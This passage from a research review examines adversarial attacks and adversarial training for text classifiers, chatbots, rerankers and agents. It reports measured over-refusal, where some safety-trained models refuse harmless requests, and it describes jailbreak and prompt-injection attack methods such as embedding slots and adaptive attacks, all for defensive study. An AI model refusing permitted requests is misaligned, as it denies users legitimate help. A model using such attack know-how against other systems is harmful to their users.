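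Jin and colleagues' figures suggest that about 8% of labels change in film reviews and 15% in SNLI. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 3 and 4 points, because each task had only 100 examples. They also don't report how often two people disagreed about an unaltered sentence, so some of the changed labels may be ordinary disagreement. The higher share for SNLI is plausible because small differences matter more there. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not.

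Zhang and colleagues also asked people for labels, but after replacing only one word. Their method first edits a film-review sentence, without trying to keep its meaning, and then looks for a synonym pair that changes the model's answer on the edited sentence. They found such edited sentences for 96% of test examples, even with a network trained to resist these synonyms. In a sample of 100 successful attacks, people perceived the same sentiment after the replacement in 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the edited ones. The model may therefore have been right to change its answer in some of these attacks. Typical synonyms would probably change the label less often, since the method picks the pair whose two words the model scores most differently.

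### Later audits and automatic judges

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a much larger audit, in which 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, including examples from nine attacks. It concludes that the attacks change how people understand the texts. Participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. The labels of those texts may still be correct, because a clumsy sentence can express a clear opinion.

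A language model could choose better substitutes because it can use the whole sentence as context. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes such an attack and reports that people and GPT-4 preferred its examples to those of earlier attacks.

A language model used as the judge may also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human labels on a different task, deciding whether a model's answer to an adversarial prompt is harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance and overestimated how often attacks succeeded. One suggested cause is that attacks produce distorted text unlike the judges' training examples. Word substitution can also produce odd text, so a language model's judgments of it need checking against human labels.

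### Raising the thresholds

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT and the success rate when they removed one of the three filters.

| | IMDb | Yelp | Film-review sentences | SNLI | MNLI |
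|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original → strict | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 | not measured | not measured |
| Attack success, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Strict, without word filter | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Strict, without sentence filter | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
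| Strict, without grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success, and the grammar checker caused very little. As with the stricter parsing filters, part of the drop occurs because the limits also reject good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues raise this objection, citing replacements that workers had accepted at lower similarities.

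Morris and colleagues then added each kind of adversarial example to BERT's training data for film reviews. Accuracy fell slightly with the original TextFooler examples and rose slightly with the strict ones. This is weak evidence for stricter filters, since there were 7,382 original examples and only 825 strict ones. Neither set made the model significantly more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported that similar training on film reviews modestly raised accuracy under attack, from 11.5% to 18.7%.

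Hauser and colleagues' own defence suggests that a classifier can tolerate many poor substitutes in its training data. They replaced up to 40% of the words in a text with random candidates of at least 0.5 similarity, favouring the less similar ones, and also trained on the original texts. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than 0.3 points. People would presumably have rejected many of these replacements, but a text can contain many bad synonyms and still have the same topic or overall opinion. The original texts may also have counteracted any wrong labels.

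The defence may work mainly by teaching the model unfamiliar words. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while their substitutes occurred only 18 times.

### Synonyms or words that merely fit

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) compares two sources of substitutes more directly. Its method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), trains on real word substitutions rather than perturbed embeddings, though Yoo and Qi call it vanilla adversarial training.

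Before each adversarial pass through the data, A2T attacks part of the training set, and the model then trains on the original and altered texts with equal weight. A2T ranks words by the size of their loss gradients, which takes one forward and backward pass and is faster than deleting the words one by one. It draws replacements from the 20 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors, filters them by word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity, and changes at most 10% of the words. A variant, A2T-MLM, takes replacements from BERT's predictions and omits the word-similarity filter.

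The table gives BERT's accuracy on unaltered text.

| Training | IMDb | Film-review sentences | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| A2T (synonyms) | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |
| A2T-MLM (BERT's predictions) | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% | 87.87% |

Replacing words with synonyms left accuracy about the same or slightly better, while replacing them with BERT's predictions lowered it on all four tasks. The loss was largest on SNLI, at 2.4 points, and RoBERTa lost 3.0 points there. Wrong labels would cause such a loss, since a word that fits the context can easily change how two sentences relate. Yoo and Qi also suspect that BERT's predictions often change the meaning, but they did not ask people to relabel the examples.

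They suggest that such examples can make a better model look less robust. If a substitution changes the right answer, the evaluation counts a model as fooled when it correctly changes its prediction and as robust when it keeps the old one. RoBERTa resisted the synonym attack better than BERT but was more vulnerable to A2T-MLM.

Training with A2T protected BERT well against the A2T attack, lowering its success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDb and from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI. TextFooler's success rate fell less, from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDb and by only about five points on SNLI, and it rose slightly on Yelp. However, TextFooler allows much looser substitutions, so some of its successes may not be errors that a good defence should prevent.

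### When synonym training hides antonyms

None of these attacks tests for over-invariance, so Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, used antonyms to test models trained on synonym substitutions. They call an example "fickle" if the model wrongly changes its answer and "obstinate" if the model wrongly keeps it. Tramèr and colleagues had already found a trade-off between these errors on images of handwritten digits.

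Chen and colleagues' main task was MNLI, which is the same task as SNLI but with more varied texts. The antonym attack replaces one word in either sentence with an antonym from WordNet and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. They left out pairs labelled "neutral", because such pairs might well still be neutral after the replacement.

Chen and colleagues trained models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms and may change every word in a sentence. SAFER does not search for the most harmful replacement. The table compares it with A2T and two versions of Chen and colleagues' own method, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT).

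| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.01% | 36.63% | 57.48% |
| | A2T | 84.44% | 21.67% | 56.51% |
| | SAFER | 83.81% | 10.61% | 63.33% |
| | BAT, pairwise | 84.03% | 26.70% | 35.47% |
| | BAT, triplet | 84.66% | 25.70% | 34.25% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.74% | 30.86% | 55.86% |
| | A2T | 86.98% | 19.78% | 56.84% |
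| | SAFER | 86.18% | 10.00% | 67.15% |
| | BAT, pairwise | 87.23% | 27.29% | 38.68% |
| | BAT, triplet | 87.44% | 27.54% | 33.02% |

SAFER greatly reduced the success of synonym attacks but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, although on SNLI the antonym success rate rose by only 2.2 points.

Chen and colleagues' results mostly do not support their claim that A2T also makes models more vulnerable to antonyms. On MNLI, A2T changed the measured vulnerability by about one point, down for BERT and up for RoBERTa. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, A2T lowered it from 44.94% to 36.27% for BERT and raised it by only 1.9 points for RoBERTa. Better resistance to synonyms therefore does not always require more over-invariance.

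The synonym list may explain part of SAFER's result. For SAFER, Chen and colleagues counted words as synonyms if their GloVe vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Antonyms can also have similar vectors, as "good" and "bad" did earlier, so some may have been on the list. If so, SAFER trained the model to keep the same label when a word was replaced by its antonym. The counter-fitted vectors that Yoo and Qi chose for A2T keep antonyms further apart. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the WordNet antonyms in their test were also on the synonym list.

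A2T also changes far fewer words than SAFER can, which could be another reason for its better antonym results. The amount of training seems to matter too. SAFER's models trained for 15 passes through the data. Smaller batches, which mean more updates per pass, made synonym attacks succeed even less often but antonym attacks succeed more often.

When attacks added or removed "not" instead of using an antonym, SAFER made the attack more successful on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

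### Pulling synonyms closer and pushing antonyms away

BAT adds a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations of some texts more alike and those of others less alike. For each training sentence x, it creates a version x_s by replacing words with synonyms and a version x_a by replacing words with antonyms. It does not check whether either version fools the model. With d for the distance between two representations, the pairwise version adds the following term to the ordinary loss:

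α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

The first part is small when the synonym version stays close to the original. The second penalises the model until the antonym version is at least a margin m away. The triplet version compares the two distances instead, and adds λ times

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

This term is zero only when the antonym version is at least m further away than the synonym version. Chen and colleagues describe d as cosine similarity, but the formulas make sense only if d grows as the representations become less alike, as one minus the similarity would, for example.

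On MNLI with BERT, the best pairwise settings were α = 1 and β = 1.2, with a margin of 1. Suppose the synonym version is at a distance of 0.1 from the original and the antonym version is at a distance of 0.2. The pairwise term is then 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.06. If training moves the antonym version to a distance of 0.9, the term falls to 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.22.

BAT's loss only has to separate the antonym version of a sentence from the original, so it does not need a label for the antonym version. This is useful because an antonym can break an entailment by making the sentences either contradictory or unrelated.

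Compared with ordinary training, BAT improved resistance to both synonym and antonym attacks and hardly changed clean accuracy. However, it protected less well against synonym attacks than synonym training did. With BERT on MNLI, these attacks succeeded about 26% of the time, compared with 22% for A2T and 11% for SAFER. Changing BAT's weights also showed a trade-off between the two kinds of resistance. A larger α, which holds synonyms closer, made antonym attacks more successful, while a larger β made synonym attacks slightly more successful.

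BAT had an advantage in the antonym test because its training and the attack both used WordNet antonyms. Its models also trained for only two or three passes, far fewer than SAFER's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

### Antonyms that leave the label alone

Replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the right answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which entails "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the first sentence odd, but the second still follows from it. A model that keeps its answer is therefore right, yet the test counts the unchanged answer as a successful attack.

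Because some antonym swaps leave the label unchanged, a perfect model would score above 0% on the antonym test. If a fifth of the sentence pairs contained such an antonym and the attack always found it, a perfect model would score 20%. Some of the increase under SAFER could then come from models that correctly ignored these swaps. The lower figures under BAT could include cases where the model wrongly changed its prediction, since BAT's loss pushes every antonym version away from the original, even when the label has not changed.

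The test also does not check whether the model's new answer is correct. If an antonym turns an entailment into a contradiction and the model answers "neutral", the attack has failed, although the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues expected antonyms to change the label in most cases and chose their tasks accordingly, but they report no human labels for the altered sentences. With such labels, they could have measured accuracy on the antonym examples and separated harmful over-invariance from justified consistency.

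## Large language models: where to place the perturbation

The right response from a chatbot is often a kind of behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. Developers use adversarial training to keep that behaviour stable under attack. One type of attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request. Another is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the user.

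Searching for attack texts during training takes a lot of computation. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried up to 240 injections for each training example, which took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with eight billion parameters. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by perturbing the prompt's embeddings with projected gradient ascent.

### Which tokens the search perturbs

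Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the usual objective. Each safety example has a harmful prompt with embeddings X, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s. The search looks for the perturbation δ that makes h most likely, and training then minimises

−a · E[ log p(s | X + δ) − log p(h | X + δ) ] − E[ log p(r | u) ]

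Here u is an ordinary prompt, r is its normal answer, and a sets the weight of the safety examples. The first part makes the safe answer more likely than the harmful one on the perturbed prompt. The second part trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

The search can perturb every token of the harmful prompt, but it doesn't change the ordinary prompts or any of the answers. Each token has its own limit ε, which Fu and Wang set at 0.05, whereas FreeLB sets one limit for all the tokens of a text combined. In a 100-token prompt, each token can therefore move ten times as far as it could if the tokens shared a single limit of 0.05 equally.

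*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes several related methods. CAPO also perturbs embeddings, but it needs no ordinary conversations because its loss keeps the model close to the original. MixAT combines embedding perturbations with attacks written in real text, including paraphrases. Latent adversarial training perturbs the network's internal states instead of the prompt's embeddings. None of these methods uses syntax or meaning to choose which tokens the embedding search may perturb.

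### When the label is a refusal

Suppose a user asks, "How do I break into a house?" Changing "house" to "car" changes the meaning, but the model should still refuse. Changing "break" to "move" makes the question harmless, so refusing would be wrong. A perturbation therefore preserves the label here if the request stays harmful, even if its meaning changes.

The safety loss makes instructions for burglary less likely and a refusal more likely. The first change does no harm, because the instructions are a bad answer to both questions, but a refusal is the wrong answer to the question about moving. If the search often turned harmful prompts into harmless ones, the model would learn to refuse too much, which is a form of over-invariance. The search may well do this, since a safety-trained model answers more readily when a prompt looks innocent.

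When a prompt contains an injected instruction, the correct answer is the one the model should have given without it. Rewording the injection leaves that answer unchanged, much as renaming a local variable leaves a program's defects unchanged. Altering other parts of the input can change the correct answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' training examples, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the accompanying data gives the range as 4 to 20. Changing 20 to 30 would make the stored answer wrong.

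### Ten added slots

Chen and colleagues tested embedding perturbations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. They added ten slots to each injected input, gave them the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of", and adjusted those embeddings to make the model more likely to follow the injection. They left the existing tokens unchanged. They then trained the model to prefer the answer to the user's request.

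The experiments tested three placements of the perturbation: scattered through the injection, grouped at a sentence boundary, and grouped at the end of the injection. Each search ran for five or ten steps. The comparison model was trained with the same loss on injections with fixed wording. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AlpacaEval2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers.

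| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% | 23.7% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% | 24.0% |
| Scattered slots, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% | 18.3% |
| Scattered slots, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% | 17.2% |
| Sentence boundary, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% | 18.4% |
| Sentence boundary, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% | 16.9% |
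| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% | 17.0% |

Training on fixed text protected against attacks better than any of the six configurations. Scattering the slots worked worst. Ten steps always gave more protection than five but reduced usefulness more, especially at sentence boundaries, where the MMLU-Pro score fell by almost half.

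These experiments left the original tokens unchanged, so they provide little evidence about perturbing a whole prompt. Perturbing every token might produce stronger attacks, but it could also alter the user's request or the data. Wrong labels are unlikely to have caused the loss of usefulness, because the slots were mostly or entirely in text that the model should ignore. A similar loss after all-token training would therefore not prove that the perturbations had changed the prompt's meaning.

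The test also favoured fixed text, because it used only fixed-template attacks. The fixed-text model failed on 84.6% to 95.1% of examples under three attacks that adapt to the model. Chen and colleagues did not run these attacks on the models trained with slots.

Another of their experiments shows that the fixed test can be misleading. With the same loss, training on injections found by searching through real text gave an attack success rate of 2.3% on the fixed test, slightly worse than the 1.8% for fixed text. Against the adaptive attacks, however, the rate was only 23.5% to 31.9%. A new loss function reduced it further, to between 7.0% and 12.3%, with no drop in average usefulness. The slots could have had a similar benefit that the fixed test didn't show.

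No study appears to have compared perturbing all prompt tokens with perturbing only those that can change without altering the prompt's meaning, at an equal budget. For prompt injection, researchers could train one model with perturbations to the whole input and another with perturbations to only the injected instruction, with the same limit on the total perturbation, and then run adaptive attacks on both.

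### A theory based on linear regression

Fu and Wang ask why perturbing embeddings should protect a model against attacks written in real tokens. They study a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, followed by a new input that the model must answer. Within a prompt, all the answers follow the same linear rule, y = w · x, but w changes from prompt to prompt.

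An embedding matrix W converts each input into a vector. Training perturbs the vectors of all N examples by up to ε each, but leaves their answers and the new input alone. At test time, an attacker changes the last M example inputs by up to ρ each, which stands for adding a harmful suffix to a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the model's error under this attack is at most

C₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

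C₁ and C₂ are constants. The singular values σ₁ to σ_d measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If W stays the same, a larger ε lowers the bound, and this is how Fu and Wang explain the method's success.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a single layer of linear attention, particular starting parameters and an embedding space with no more dimensions than the input. It also replaces the adversarial loss with a simpler upper bound. Training can also change W, so the singular values may shift as ε grows.

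A lower bound on risk in this model doesn't necessarily mean the model is useful. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, the prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows if W is fixed. A model that always predicts zero is immune to changes in its examples because its output does not depend on them. The bound allows for this because C₂ does not shrink, so the bound cannot distinguish useful robustness from over-invariance.

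The theory also doesn't help decide where to place the perturbation. In its setting, the right answer depends only on w and the new input. The training perturbation changes neither, so it always preserves the label, which isn't guaranteed in real prompts.

The bound does suggest a change to training. Fu and Wang add a penalty that makes the singular values more equal:

b · [ (σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)² ]

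Here σ̄ is the average of the singular values and b is a weight. Suppose there are two singular values, 2 and 0.5, and ε is 0.5. The fraction in the bound is then 16.06/0.125, or about 128. If both values were 1.25, which has the same average, the fraction would be 4.88/2.50, or about 2.

The penalty was tested on six chat models. The table gives the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks, calculated from the paper's results. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older model, adjusted for answer length.

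| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous | With penalty | Win rate: original | Continuous | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
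| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous adversarial training protected every model but lowered win rates by 14 to 75 points. The penalty did not improve both robustness and usefulness for any model. It made Vicuna and Mistral more useful but less robust, Llama-2 and Qwen more robust but less useful, and Llama-3.1 and Gemma worse on both measures.

Even the gains may not come from the penalty, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the safety loss, from 0.5 in ordinary continuous training to 0.1 when they added the penalty. That change alone could make a model more useful. They varied the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 and found little effect, but they did not test the lower safety weight without the penalty.

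### Gradient-chosen swaps and readable ones

Errors are easier to define for models that score texts than for models that write them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies retrievers and rerankers, which find and sort passages for a search query, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if it lifts an irrelevant passage to first place or a rejected answer above the preferred one.

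They compared several kinds of training. One used a single gradient step to perturb the embeddings of every token, including those in the query or prompt. Others changed the text of the passages or answers by swapping tokens chosen using the gradient, inserting unrelated text, paraphrasing, or making simple edits such as deleting a letter.

For token swaps, simple edits and inserted sentences, the loss penalises the model only if the altered text scores higher than the original. These changes therefore do not have to preserve the label fully. If a swap ruins a good answer, the score should fall, and the loss allows that. The constraint is wrong only when a change improves the text. Paraphrase training is stricter because it pushes the two scores to be equal.

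The test attacks included gradient-chosen swaps and more readable swaps, in which a language model proposed words that fit the context. No model trained on the readable swaps. The table shows the average number of edits an attack needed, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Task score is the average performance on ordinary benchmarks.

| Training | Reranker: gradient swaps | Readable swaps | Task score | Reward model: gradient swaps | Readable swaps | Task score |
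|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.8 | 87.6 | 61.5 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 63.3 |
| Every token's embedding | 76.2 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 123 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 178 | 111 | 61.5 | 258 | 76.2 | 63.2 |
| Simple edits | 106 | 115 | 62.1 | 176 | 71.4 | 63.0 |
| Inserted text | 52.4 | 82.5 | 61.9 | 142 | 73.5 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 55.4 | 87.5 | 62.3 | 118 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 151 | 116 | 62.4 | 272 | 83.1 | 62.9 |

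Training on gradient-chosen swaps nearly tripled the number of gradient-chosen edits an attack needed. The number of readable swaps needed rose by only 27% for the reranker and 57% for the reward model. Perturbing every embedding helped less in all four comparisons, although it kept or improved the task score. Training on paraphrases, the changes most clearly meant to preserve meaning, did not protect the reranker.

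A swap, a paraphrase and an embedding step have no common measure of size, so this comparison does not give the methods equal perturbation budgets. However, Tamber and colleagues chose each method's strength separately, based on its loss on unaltered validation data, so no method had to use settings tuned for another.

Given enough edits, readable swaps still succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model. Some of these successes may not be model errors, since hundreds of plausible word changes could make an irrelevant passage relevant.

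Robustness to swaps also did little to protect against inserted text. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised the ordinary reranker's score for a relevant passage 21.1% of the time. The rate was 20.1% after embedding training and 21.8% after training on gradient-chosen swaps, but only 0.2% after training on inserted text.

### Perturbed features or paraphrases

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares an unconstrained perturbation with paraphrases more directly. Its detector removes malicious sentences before an AI agent reads a text. A small network classifies each sentence using two vectors. One represents the sentence alone, and the other represents how the sentence changes the embedding of the query and full text.

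One version of adversarial training shifts these vectors for malicious sentences, changing each number by up to ε in the direction that makes the network miss them. The shifted vectors may not correspond to any real sentence. The other version uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious text and computes new vectors from the paraphrases, which are real text and should still be malicious. Researchers can vary the share of altered examples in training with either version.

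The two versions gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more usefulness. This may be because a shifted vector can land among harmless sentences, which would teach the detector to delete useful text, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also did not match the size of the two changes, and they perturbed whole-sentence features, so the result does not show which tokens to perturb.

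Most of the protection came from the detector rather than from adversarial training. On AgentDojo, where an agent uses tools such as email and banking, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time with no defence and 8.0% with the detector before adversarial training. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 65.8% to 57.6%. Adversarial training could reduce attack success to zero with a modest further loss of usefulness. This loss was small for banking and workplace messaging, but large for tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where security improved little.

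### Refusing harmless requests

General knowledge tests can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, so Zhang and colleagues measured it separately with 40 simple ones. They also tested WARDEN, which weights each perturbed prompt in proportion to exp(loss/T), so prompts with a higher loss get more weight. A smaller T concentrates training on the hardest prompts. If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets about 1.2 times as much weight when T is 10, and 7.4 times as much when T is 1.

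In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test. "Released" models came from earlier researchers, while Zhang and colleagues trained the "retrained" ones with public code.

| Model | Training | Average attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| | Continuous, retrained | 7.5% | 57.1% | 90% |
| | CAPO, retrained | 22.6% | 58.2% | 97.5% |
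| | CAPO with WARDEN, T recomputed at each step | 12.1% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| | MixAT, released | 1.3% | 57.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.0% | 64.9% | 100% |
| | Continuous, released | 1.3% | 63.5% | 85% |
| | Continuous, retrained | 6.3% | 64.2% | 100% |
| | Continuous with WARDEN, T learned | 0% | 63.6% | 65% |

Adding WARDEN to CAPO halved Zephyr's score on harmless requests but lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues mention over-refusal mainly for Llama-3, although Zephyr's harmless score fell further. Other WARDEN versions kept the harmless score at or near 100%, so reweighting does not always cause such a drop.

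Wrong labels could explain the bad cases. If the search turns a harmful prompt into a harmless one, the label still calls for a refusal, so a model that answers the prompt has a high loss and WARDEN gives that mislabeled example extra weight. Nobody has checked whether this happened. The two versions of continuous training on Llama-3 also differ by 15 points on harmless requests, so some of the variation probably comes from the training run or its settings.

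MixAT's result for Zephyr combines strong protection with few refusals, which is encouraging for methods that use real text. But each attack test used only 40 prompts, and MixAT changes more than the placement of the perturbation. The harmless requests were also simple. Questions that differ from a harmful request by one word, such as how to move into a house, would be a stricter test of over-invariance.
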